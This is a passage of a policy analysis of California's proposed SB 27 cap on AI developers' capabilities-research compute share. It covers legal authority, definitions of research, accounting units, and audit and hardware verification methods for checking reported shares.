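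Some supporters of regulation share this worry. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), published in the left-leaning magazine *The New Republic*, argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. SB 27 meets that condition so far, because its sponsors are the attorney general and two advocacy groups.

The regulator could still be captured later, in a different way. The largest companies could lobby every quarter for a generous cap rather than for rules that keep newcomers out, and they would have more money and technical knowledge than anyone arguing for a strict cap. The public would then pay for an agency that produced little of the intended delay.

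No one can know how a particular agency will behave until it has the power to set the cap. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of misuse beforehand by setting the cap with a published formula, requiring the agency to explain every change, and making its powers expire unless the legislature renews them. A formula would protect companies from arbitrary decisions but would leave the agency less able to respond to surprises.

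### Whether California has the authority

Many of the chips that SB 27 would affect are in other states. Colossus 1, for example, is in Tennessee. American courts have long held that the Constitution limits how far a state may burden trade between states, and a company could argue that California has no authority to restrict research in a Tennessee data centre.

California's position is helped by *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the state's pork comes from elsewhere. But that law regulates sales inside California, whereas SB 27 would regulate the research itself. The state could answer that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where managers decide how to use the chips. It's hard to predict which argument would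 win.

The federal government might also try to override the law. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), by the technology writer Mike Masnick, argues that such an order can't stop states from legislating. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, also argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order. Masnick and EPIC are defending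 the states' right to legislate, which doesn't mean they support a research cap.

A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but the Justice Department can challenge one in court and Congress can override one by passing a federal law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. SB 27's cap fits that description almost perfectly. If Congress passed such a ban in 2027, it would last until 2030, well after the period that most worries the cap's supporters. Federal proposals have since moved away from preemption, and none of the three major ones that Transformer described in December would override stronger state laws.

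The monthly reports could face a separate legal challenge. xAI has already asked a federal court to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. The court refused, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A win for the state would help it defend the reports but would do little to settle whether it may limit research.

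Courts and Congress will have to settle who has the authority to impose a cap, since more research on AI cannot. The timing matters as much as the final ruling. If a judge suspended the cap during the litigation, the state could win its case only after the months when the cap mattered most.

### Objections to a share in particular

Some people who accept the need for limits, such as Roon, still object to setting them as a share of compute. Such a cap applies equally to all frontier research, so an experiment that makes a chatbot cheaper to run counts as much toward the limit as an equally large one in which an AI system redesigns its successor. A general research cap fails the first of IFP's five criteria for near-term policy, which is that policy should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

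Another criterion is that a policy should do little harm if the danger never appears. A strict cap would slow useful research either way, whereas a waiting period would have little effect if AI turned out to be poor at improving itself. A cap does better on a third criterion, that a policy should not slow the spread of existing AI, because it leaves companies free to serve customers.

IFP also warns against putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage, which a cap on research's share of computing power could do. A company that refused to release any model until it understood how the model worked would have no customers, so it would use nearly all its chips for research. It would break a 20% cap however few chips it had. A reckless competitor could comply by selling access to its models on a huge scale. Lawmakers could fix this by exempting research that uses less than a fixed total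 amount of computing power.

The cap's failure to distinguish dangerous research from harmless research is harder to fix. A narrower rule would restrict only dangerous research, but officials would have to recognise it before the experiment was over, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their work as harmless. Supporters of the cap accept that it restricts too much because they doubt that anyone can reliably tell the two kinds apart. To test this, several auditors could independently classify the same sample of a company's projects by danger. If they largely agreed, and companies could not easily mislead them, the case for a narrower rule would be much stronger.

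## Can capabilities research be separated from everything else?

A research cap limits the share of a developer's total compute that goes to capabilities research, so lawmakers have to define both quantities and choose a unit for measuring them. Even if they define research correctly, counting too much compute in the total would weaken the limit.

### What counts as research

Chips do the same arithmetic when a model answers a customer as when it generates training data. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of an earlier model, o1. A definition of capabilities research therefore has to depend on what the company does with the output.

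Westover and Sheffield wanted a definition of "capabilities activities" such that cutting them would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies rearranged or renamed their work to escape the definition. They also wanted reasonable experts to agree on how to classify most projects, even if they disagreed about how useful a project was.

Westover and Sheffield's definition exempts three main kinds of work: service to outside users, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Building a billing page or a phone app would presumably count as narrow product development, but training the model to be better at spreadsheets would not, because the cap is meant to slow improvements to models. If auditors found the exemptions for safety and product work too hard to apply, they would consider dropping one or both.

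Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research go uncounted. This is sensible for a rule that companies have a strong incentive to evade. A company that has to count a harmless project loses some chips, but once one company finds a gap in the definition, every company can exploit it. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. In a fleet of one million H100-equivalents, a project that uses 1,000 of them changes the share by only 0.1 percentage points, so auditors can concentrate on the largest jobs. They would still have to add up similar small jobs, because a company could otherwise divide a large project into hundreds of pieces.

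### Customer conversations

Most customer conversations have nothing to do with research, but a company can save them and train its next model on them. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would mark each request that feeds into training. The compute behind those requests would count towards capabilities even if the company trained only on a paraphrase. A company under a cap would therefore have a good reason to be selective about which conversations it trains on. In Dean and Larsen's example, training on all of them would raise the capabilities share from 20% to 71%.

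A company may train a model in September on conversations from March, long after it has published its figures for March. The simplest solution is to count the compute in the month the training happens.

Training on selected outputs is harder to deal with. If a model practising inside the company attempts a problem 100 times and learns from its two best attempts, all 100 count as capabilities research. If customers ask for 100 similar attempts and the company trains on the best two, only those two clearly count. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect a lot of good training data this way while reporting very little compute for capabilities research. AI Futures Project's suggested ban on training with customer data would avoid this, but companies would lose a useful way to correct their products' mistakes.

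### Coding agents

Product staff and researchers may use the same coding agent. Suppose a company with one million H100-equivalents runs its agents on 60,000 of them. Product staff use 35,000 and researchers use 20,000. The other 5,000 run agents that work on software both groups need, such as the code that runs models efficiently.

The company could sort this work by job title, but a researcher could then ask a colleague on the product team to run the agent. Dean and Larsen's log would contain better evidence, including the account that made each request and usually a transcript. Auditors could classify the work by what the agent did.

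Under a rule that favors over-counting, the shared software counts as capabilities research, because code that makes a chatbot cheaper to run also speeds up the practice attempts in reinforcement learning. The company would therefore report 25,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of its fleet. Counting all internal use of agents would be simpler, but it would add 35,000 H100-equivalents, more than a sixth of the research allowed by a 20% cap, so the company would have a strong reason to argue for the more complicated rule.

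Training the agent is easier to classify. It counts in full, even if the company intends to sell the agent, because it produces a more capable model.

### Safety methods that improve the model

Counting too much work as capabilities research does the most harm to safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A rule that counted all mixed work as capabilities research would include this method.

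In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for measuring the money and compute that go into a model. One exempts work done only to reduce risks to society, provided that it doesn't also make the model more capable. Examples include training a model to refuse criminal requests and testing it for national security risks. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that others could audit. Casper and colleagues expect difficult cases, partly because of "safetywashing", in which companies present capabilities work as safety work.

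A strict exemption makes safetywashing harder, but it leaves mixed safety work under the cap, where it competes for chips with research that earns money. If most research is mixed, as AI Futures Project expects, this could affect a large part of safety work. A company short of research chips might drop research on a promising way to supervise its agents before dropping a training run. The August plan's publication rule avoids this problem.

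Dean and Larsen would need to settle how much an activity can benefit capabilities before it counts as capabilities compute. They define capabilities compute as anything with "any positive capabilities effects". But their category for other research allows "minimal" effects, and they describe safety-related inference as lacking "significant" ones. A company and its auditor could reasonably disagree about which threshold applies. Dean and Larsen say the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can use exempt compute for large gains in capabilities.

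That seems right for a strict cap. In the paper's example, once the cap begins, 110,000 H100-equivalents go to research with little effect on capabilities. If half of that work were really capabilities research, the company would be using 255,000 for capabilities, which is 28% more than the 200,000 it reported but still far less than the 660,000 it used before the cap. The same misclassification could cancel out a mild cap almost entirely, because a company might need to reclassify only a few per cent of its fleet to comply.

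### Bought data and outsourced research

A company can also benefit from research that other firms do on their own chips. Casper and colleagues would therefore count the compute behind a developer's purchases and partnerships as well as its own work. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3.

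The buyer of a dataset often won't know how much compute the seller used, so Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates, such as those based on market prices. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid around $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour in 2024. At that price, $1 billion buys about 59,000 H100-equivalents for a year. If a developer with one million H100-equivalents spent that much on AI-generated data, and the whole price counted as compute, the purchase would use 29% of its annual allowance under a 20% cap.

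This method would usually overstate the compute, since part of the price pays for staff and profit. But it could understate the compute if the seller sold the same data to ten developers for a tenth of the price each, because each developer would report only a tenth of the compute used to produce it.

Casper and colleagues wouldn't count models and datasets that anyone can download for free, because the origins of such material are often hard to trace and every competitor can use it. They would make an exception for material that the developer itself released shortly before starting a new model, for example within six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and count only the compute for the second half.

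SB 27 may leave a larger gap. Lifland and colleagues worry that startups could use the largest developers' models for AI research without a waiting period and without using up anyone's research allowance. The results could then reach those developers.

Such an arrangement would both lower the computing power a developer reports for research and raise the amount it reports for customers. Suppose a developer has one million H100-equivalents, uses 300,000 for capabilities research and has to meet a 20% cap. It stops generating some of its own training data and sells a startup enough model access to generate the same data, which takes 100,000 H100-equivalents. The developer now meets the cap by reporting 200,000 for research and 100,000 more for customers, although the same chips are still doing the same work.

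At $1.95 an hour, that much compute costs about $1.7 billion a year, which is more than the spending threshold in SB 27. The bill still wouldn't cover the startup unless it had also trained a model with more than 1e25 FLOP, which a firm that only generates data doesn't need to do. The main obstacle to outsourcing is secrecy. For its most valuable experiments, a developer would have to show another firm how its models work, and that firm's staff might later join a competitor.

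Casper and colleagues define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, which would cover a startup working under contract. The definition might not cover a startup that a developer only invests in and then buys a year later. Lawmakers could address this by adding the startup's recent research to the buyer's total when the sale goes through.

### Which chips belong in the total

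A percentage cap allows more research at a company with more total computing power. For example, one company might only build AI, while another has an identical AI division and also runs search, advertising and a cloud business. Each has one million H100-equivalents for AI. The second company uses another 600,000 for search and advertising and rents out 400,000 to cloud customers. The table shows how much research a 20% cap would allow each company.

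| Compute included in the total | Company that only builds AI (H100-equivalents) | Company with other businesses (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| AI division | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| AI division, search and advertising | 200,000 | 320,000 |
| AI division, search, advertising and cloud | 200,000 | 400,000 |

If both companies had been using 500,000 for research, the first would have to cut that by 60% and the second by only 20%.

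For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had about half of Google's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would put Google's total at roughly 3.2 million H100-equivalents. Under a 20% cap, DeepMind could use about 317,000 for research if only its own compute counted. If all of Google's compute counted, it could use about 633,000, or 40% of its own compute.

It would be fairer to count only the AI division, but separating AI from the rest of the company's computing is also difficult. Epoch AI tries to leave out ordinary business uses such as choosing advertisements, but says the distinction isn't necessarily clean. It also has no general definition that separates frontier AI from uses such as generating images or video. If a frontier model writes the answer at the top of a page of search results, Google could reasonably call that either search or AI service. Under a cap, it would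 prefer AI service, because a larger total would allow more research. Regulators who over-count research to be cautious should therefore leave doubtful uses out of the total.

Rented chips should count toward only one company's total. xAI agreed to rent roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic. If both companies counted them, a 20% cap would allow xAI to use another 60,000 H100-equivalents for research, even though Anthropic was using the rented chips. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its estimates by leaving out compute that a parent company rents to others.

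A similar argument supports leaving out chips that a cloud company uses to sell a developer's models. If the developer cannot move those chips to research, it gives up nothing by leaving them with customers, so it shouldn't get a larger research allowance for them. The argument is especially strong for the Microsoft servers that run OpenAI's models because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from them since April 2026.

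Idle chips should stay out as well. Otherwise a company could increase its allowance by installing new racks early and leaving them switched off.

### Chip-hours, H100-equivalents or operations

Even when everyone agrees which chips are doing research, the research share depends on how the company measures computing power. Counting chip-hours treats every chip as equal, whereas counting H100-equivalents gives more weight to faster chips. Counting operations measures the arithmetic the chips actually perform, which is usually well below their peak.

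Suppose a developer has 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 100,000 of Amazon's slower Trainium2 chips, and uses one type for research and the other to serve customers. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 is equivalent to 2.53 H100s and a Trainium2 to about 0.66. To count operations, assume that research chips average 30% of their peak speed and the chips that serve customers average 15%.

| Unit | Research share with research on GB200s | Research share with research on Trainium2s |
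|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 50% | 50% |
| H100-equivalents | 79% | 21% |
| Operations performed | 89% | 34% |

For example, the developer's GB200s add up to 253,000 H100-equivalents and its Trainium2s to about 66,000. If the GB200s do the research, research accounts for 253,000 of the 319,000 total, or 79%. The developer could report anything from 21% to 89%, even though it uses half its chips for research in every case.

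Chip-hours are the worst unit for a cap because a developer could fill its total with old, slow chips that serve customers and keep the fast ones for research. H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak speed, are better because a GB200 can do much more research than a Trainium2. But peak speed is misleading for work that depends more on memory. When a language model writes text, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's weights than calculating with them. According to the manufacturers' specifications, a Trainium2 has about 66% of an H100's peak speed but 87% of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data. A developer could therefore generate training data on Trainium2s and report less research than the chips were doing.

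New chip designs make this worse. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points to several designs that differ in what limits their speed, including some that keep data in fast on-chip memory, and argues that a single trend line is no longer enough to predict growth in useful computing power.

SB 27 lets each developer choose how to count operations. Lifland and colleagues point out that a developer can pick the method and the arrangement of chips that produce the lowest research share. They also think this is unfair, because a developer with a wider mix of chips has more ways to lower its share.

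The measured research share depends partly on how arithmetic of different precision is counted. A GB200 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. Suppose a developer divides its GB200s equally between 8-bit research and 4-bit customer service, and runs both for the same number of hours at the same fraction of peak speed. If every operation counts the same, the research share is 33%, even though research uses half the chips.

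A developer could also leave part of its research out of the count. Casper and colleagues criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for counting only end-to-end training and excluding repeated calculations and abandoned versions of a model. Casper and colleagues would count everything the hardware does, even unnecessary calculations. The guidelines deal with the compute behind a single model, but a developer that applied them to a research cap could leave out most of its research, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024.

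### Common accounting rules

Lawmakers could partly fix this by publishing one conversion table for all developers. Dean and Larsen would at least make each company publish the ratios it used. A common table wouldn't stop a company from running its research on the chips the table undervalues, but reporting the share in several units would make that easier to spot. A company that reported 21% in H100-equivalents and 50% in chip-hours would have to explain the difference.

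Casper and colleagues would also require itemised reports that explain every estimate and exemption, and regular updates as the technology changes. They favour separate thresholds for money and compute because a developer can often replace one with the other. Human-written data, for example, is expensive but needs hardly any compute. A research cap could likewise limit both compute and spending, though a spending limit might discourage a company from hiring safety researchers.

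These principles were designed to measure how much computing power goes into one model, so they don't settle every question about a share. If lawmakers exempt safety research from the cap, they still have to decide whether to count it in the total used to calculate the share. If they do, chips added for safety enlarge the allowance for capabilities research, just as chips added for customers do. That would give companies a reason to do more safety work, but it would also partly undo the delay.

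Developers have begun to publish their own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how Anthropic allocates its compute, and the company plans to have outside evaluators check such measures. A reader could compare these figures with a competitor's only if both companies used the same definition of research, the same kind of total and the same unit.

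### A similar rule for health insurers

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care and improving its quality, or 85% for large employers' plans. Insurers that fall short must refund the difference to their customers. The rule leaves at most 20% or 15% for administration and profit, much as a minimum share of computing power for customers limits what a developer can keep for research.

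An insurer that collects $100 and spends $75 on care can meet the 80% requirement by cutting its premium to $93.75. It can also keep the premium at $100 and let spending on care rise to $80. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) compared insurers that were below the threshold with those already above it. The insurers below it met the rule mainly by letting their costs rise. Their spending on medical claims rose almost exactly as much as they needed to close the gap, by about 7% for individual plans and 2% for group plans. Premiums did not fall, although lawmakers had hoped they would.

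AI developers could respond in a similar way, by adding computing power for customers without cutting research. A company that uses 500,000 H100-equivalents for research and 500,000 for customers would meet a 20% cap if it added 1.5 million more for customers. At $1.95 an hour each, the extra chips would cost about $26 billion a year. That is about half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, and customers would pay for at least some of the new service.

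Some insurers have also counted overheads such as office space and marketing as improving the quality of care, which led the federal government to tighten its rules in 2022. An AI developer could stretch such definitions more easily, because one experiment can serve several purposes, whereas most medical claims are bills from an outside doctor or hospital.

In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. An insurer can increase its medical spending fairly quickly, but a developer that wants 1.5 million more chips has to find them, power them and attract enough customers to use them. In the first months of a cap, it would probably have to move chips out of research. The study measured how insurers responded to a limit on administration and profit, whereas this cap would limit research. A developer might give up a good deal of profit to protect its research, for instance by offering customers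 cheap or free service to increase its total computing use.

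## Can the shares be checked across data centres?

A developer's records of its experiments, unlike an insurer's medical bills, are mainly in its own computers, so nobody can rely on the shares it publishes until someone has checked those records. Outsiders can seldom check what AI companies publish about themselves. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that only 21% of the claims, or about 13, could be verified directly from the information released with them.

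Lifland points out that a company could misdescribe what its known chips are doing or hide other chips. Good records help an auditor catch false descriptions, but they don't include unlogged jobs, so finding hidden chips takes evidence from outside the records.

### From a job log to a published share

Dean and Larsen's proposed procedure begins with a database of every job on the company's chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. The other details depend on the kind of job.

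| Kind of job | Person or account | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Employee who owns the job | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Service to customers | Customer's account | Model, amount of text, transcript if stored, whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Internal account | Model, amount of text, transcript if stored, whether it feeds into training, research jobs it launched |
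| Monitoring | Employee who owns the job | Model, amount of text, transcript if stored, jobs it monitors |

In the sample log, one research job has used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and its entry lists the job's owner, training script and dataset. The links between jobs will matter more as agents do more of the research. If an agent starts an experiment that starts three more, an auditor can follow the links back to a project.

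The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit, sorts the jobs into capabilities research and other uses, and adds up the chip-hours for each. AI would do part of the sorting, and an auditor who used the company's own model might repeat its mistakes, so a different model would be safer.

The company also has to estimate how much of its compute was idle. A fleet of one million H100-equivalents has 336 million H100-hours available in two weeks. If the logged jobs account for 93% of them, the other 23.5 million should be idle time. The auditor has to check this estimate, because an idle chip and an unlogged job leave the same gap in the database.

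The published report would list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, along with the random sample of about 30 non-capabilities projects. A project's chance of entering the sample is proportional to the compute it uses. If a tenth of the compute reported as non-capabilities really went to capabilities research, the chance of at least one such project appearing in a sample of 30 would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 1% did, the chance would be 26% for one report but 98% over half a year of fortnightly reports. To catch such a project, readers would still have to recognise it as capabilities research from a short description.

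Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports through a channel that punishes false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. Chief executives and boards would then have a strong reason to check the figures themselves. This would not stop a determined executive from lying, or a group of employees from hiding a project from their managers. Two of the problems that worry Dean and Larsen most, research on outside chips and misclassifying capabilities work, can occur without explicit deception, so they recommend that each report state directly that the company does neither.

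An auditor would then verify the report. SB 27 leaves this step until October 2028.

### What an auditor can compare the log with

The auditor first needs a list of the company's chips. They can build it from purchase records, leases and cloud bills, then test it by visiting a sample of sites. The list goes out of date quickly. A fleet that doubles every six months, as OpenAI's has done recently, grows by 6% in about two weeks.

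Public estimates are far too rough to check the shares. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 is more than 900,000 H100-equivalents wide, so nobody could use it to find a hidden cluster of 100,000. An auditor with the actual invoices could make a much more precise estimate.

Chip makers may also be able to help by verifying where chips are. Nvidia plans to do this at specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States with a tool that covers 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It has given no start date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They could show that a chip had moved to another continent, but not which of two neighbouring data centres held it or what it was being used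 for.

Electricity is a useful second check. OpenAI's reported power capacity is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 would need roughly 110 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from the company supplying the power. Meters can also help confirm that supposedly idle chips are idle, since a busy chip draws much more power. But a chip can draw a lot of power whether it is working for a researcher or a customer.

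Revenue can help answer that question, but only roughly. A company that says customers use half of its chips should have enough demand to fill them. However, revenue per chip varies a great deal because prices change and many people use free products. The revenue figures can also mislead. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. A few weeks earlier, a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026), the gap reportedly arose because investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which, unlike OpenAI's, includes sales through cloud partners. An auditor who used the higher figure would overestimate how much business ran on OpenAI's own chips.

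Interviews can fill some of the gaps. A researcher usually knows how many chips their team gets and how long it waits for them. If the log shows 5,000 chips for a team whose members describe experiments on 20,000, the auditor can investigate the discrepancy. Auditors with little time could start with the largest jobs, as inspectors would in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*.

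When a developer rents chips, the owner keeps its own record of them. For example, an auditor could compare Anthropic's log for Colossus 1 with xAI's bills. The totals may differ even if both companies are honest, because a bill can cover all the time a customer has reserved, including hours when the chips were idle. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the companies behind the largest computing deals each disclose their side in their own documents, under their own rules. If a developer rented from five owners, its auditor would therefore have five sets of records to reconcile, and might have no right to inspect the owners' books. Lawmakers could solve much of this by making every owner report, in a common format, the chip-hours it supplies to each large developer.

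Data centre owners can sometimes see more than a developer's total computing use. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist derived a way for cloud companies to detect developers that split or modify their jobs to avoid regulation. They made realistic assumptions about what these companies can observe. But when a developer spreads its work across several owners' data centres, each owner sees only part of the pattern, so someone would have to combine their evidence.

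### Customer traffic that nobody stores

Many organisations with sensitive data, such as health or financial records, do not want an AI company to keep it. Under zero data retention, the company does not store their requests or the model's answers. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* that OpenAI is making this available to eligible business customers for its frontier models.

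For this traffic, the log that Dean and Larsen propose would still show the account, the model, the time and the amount of text, but there would be no transcript. An auditor could count the traffic but could not tell whether the model had summarised medical records or generated training data for another AI developer.

The missing transcripts are partly reassuring, because a company cannot train its next model on conversations it never kept. The auditor could inspect the software that handles requests to confirm that it discards the conversations. Customer records also help, because a hospital group that has paid the normal price for its traffic, for example, is probably a real customer with no connection to AI research.

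OpenAI has also previewed a safety system meant to identify patterns of misuse without exposing what customers write. A similar system might estimate how much of the unread traffic is AI research. The auditor would have to test it on conversations they were allowed to read, but would not know how well it worked on the rest.

A regulator could instead count all unread traffic as capabilities research, in keeping with the general preference for over-counting, but this would be harsh. If a tenth of a company's compute served these customers, they would use up half of a 20% allowance, and the company might stop offering them privacy. Dean and Larsen would also allow missing transcripts for internal use, but there is less reason for that exception, because a regulator could require companies to record what their own staff and agents ask models to do.

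### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only has to disclose its research share gains fairly little by misreporting it, but a company under a strict cap could gain hundreds of thousands of chips for research. They discuss seven kinds of attack on the procedure and argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. Nobody has yet tested this estimate by auditing a company under a real cap.

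How much the 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. A cap applies to a company's total compute, and an error of 6% of that total would be substantial. The table shows what the error would mean for a company with one million H100-equivalents.

| Cap | Research allowed (H100-equivalents) | Research possible with the error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 260,000 | 30% |
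| 15% | 150,000 | 210,000 | 40% |

A 6% error in the research figure alone would be much less serious. The true share could then reach 21.2% under a 20% cap, or 15.9% under a 15% cap. Planning for the larger error would be prudent, since a law that works despite it would also work with the smaller one.

As with misclassified research, the error would weaken a mild cap far more than a strict one. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that ended up with 260,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research instead of 200,000 would still have made 87% of the intended cut. If a company used half of its compute for research and the cap were 45%, the error would be larger than the required cut.

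A regulator could allow for the error by setting a lower limit on the reported share. To be confident that the true research share stayed below 20%, it would have to cap the reported share at 14%. For a true limit of 15%, the cap would be 9%. But honest companies would then lose 30% or 40% of their research allowance because of what others might be hiding, so they would have a good reason to support better audits.

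### Stronger kinds of evidence

Companies and governments could add several kinds of evidence to an ordinary audit. Some are already in use, while others exist only as designs.

| Evidence | What it can show | Whom others must trust | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Wrongdoing that an employee has seen | The employee and the investigators | In use |
| Auditors with employee-level access | Whether the log matches the code, the machines and what staff describe | The auditor | Tried for risk assessments, planned for compute |
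| Cryptographic attestation and proofs | Which software a chip loaded, or which model produced an answer | The chip maker, or the mathematics and the software behind a proof | Attestation on sale, proofs for large models in research |
| Network monitors | What data enters and leaves a group of chips | Inspectors who can examine the devices | Designed |
| Purpose-built hardware | Whether chips do only permitted kinds of work | Whoever designs, makes and installs it | Mostly designed, with early experiments |

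Relying on whistleblowers costs little, and they may know things that no log contains, such as an instruction to describe an experiment as safety work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection as one of four approaches to verification, along with audits, software and hardware. Whistleblowing depends on someone noticing the problem and being willing to report it. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer employees may know what the chips are being used for.

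Auditors with employee-level access can look for problems without waiting for a report. They could choose a rack at random, find its current job in the log and ask the job's owner about it. Amodei's outline for legislation would require companies to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to check whether safety controls work as described. Lifland supports this. AB 1 would also place evaluators inside companies.

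An auditor needs to be independent as well as skilled. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) describes how the firm helped design and set up the controlled computing environment behind an assurance framework for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The firm wants third-party oversight to become a permanent part of AI deployment, and acknowledges its own interest in the outcome. The paper does not settle how to accredit auditors, control their conflicts of interest or assign liability for their mistakes. These questions matter just as much for compute audits, especially if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

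Cryptography can replace some of this trust. With attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a secret key that its maker installed. Nvidia's H100s and newer Blackwell chips already have features of this kind. An auditor who trusts Nvidia can confirm what software a particular chip loaded, but learns nothing about chips that send no statement.

Other methods identify the model that produced an answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a compact fingerprint of the intermediate numbers that a model calculates as it responds. Someone with a copy of the model can repeat the calculation and compare the fingerprints, which reveals unauthorised changes to the model. But a frontier developer will not readily give an auditor a copy of its best model.

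A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. But in February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best methods for language models were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) has since described a faster system, FlashProve, in which the provider commits to a model in advance and can then prove that each response came from it.

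Auditors may not need a proof of every answer. A random sample would discourage most cheating if the company had to record its answers before learning which ones it must prove. Even if proving an answer cost a thousand times as much as producing it, proving one in 100,000 would add only 1% to the cost of inference.

Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing rules. They would suit a waiting period particularly well, since an auditor could confirm that the answers researchers received came from an older, permitted model. They are less useful for a research cap, because they do not show what an answer will be used for. Proofs for training are less developed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that rules based on training compute still rely on companies' own reports because there is no technical method for verifying training.

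Network monitors could show more of what a whole data centre is doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that tap the connections to the servers, and a secure set of computers that re-runs some of the declared work and compares the results. Those computers would release only a report in a format that both sides had agreed. The two sides would rely on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring, so they would not need to trust any digital part of the system.

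Re-running a random sample of the declared results works well as a check. If 1% of the results were false, an inspector who re-ran 1,000 of them at random would miss every false one less than once in 20,000 attempts. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* says the aim is to make any evasion either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. This only works for chips whose connections the monitors cover, so inspectors would still have to look for other chips and cables.

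Sensors could also be attached to the power supply. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, wrapped a coil around a chip's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or running inference. A statistical model learned what the current looked like during idle time and inference, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised by five methods. When the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the model detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

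The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine readings or ignore brief alarms. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the recording is incomplete, the monitor sounds the alarm almost constantly, which makes the problem obvious. If the recording includes forbidden work, the monitor can fail without any sign of a problem.

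A more ambitious approach is to build chips that enforce a rule themselves. The chips in today's fleets were not designed for this, but newer chips would soon outnumber them. If a developer's fleet doubled every six months and every new chip had the necessary features, half the fleet would have them after six months and three quarters after a year. The slow part would be designing chips that rival companies or governments would trust.

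### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

Most of the technical methods are better at distinguishing training from inference than research from serving customers. According to the United Nations brief, the split of compute between training and inference can be verified today or in the near future. That is useful for a research cap but not enough, because much of reinforcement learning is itself inference.

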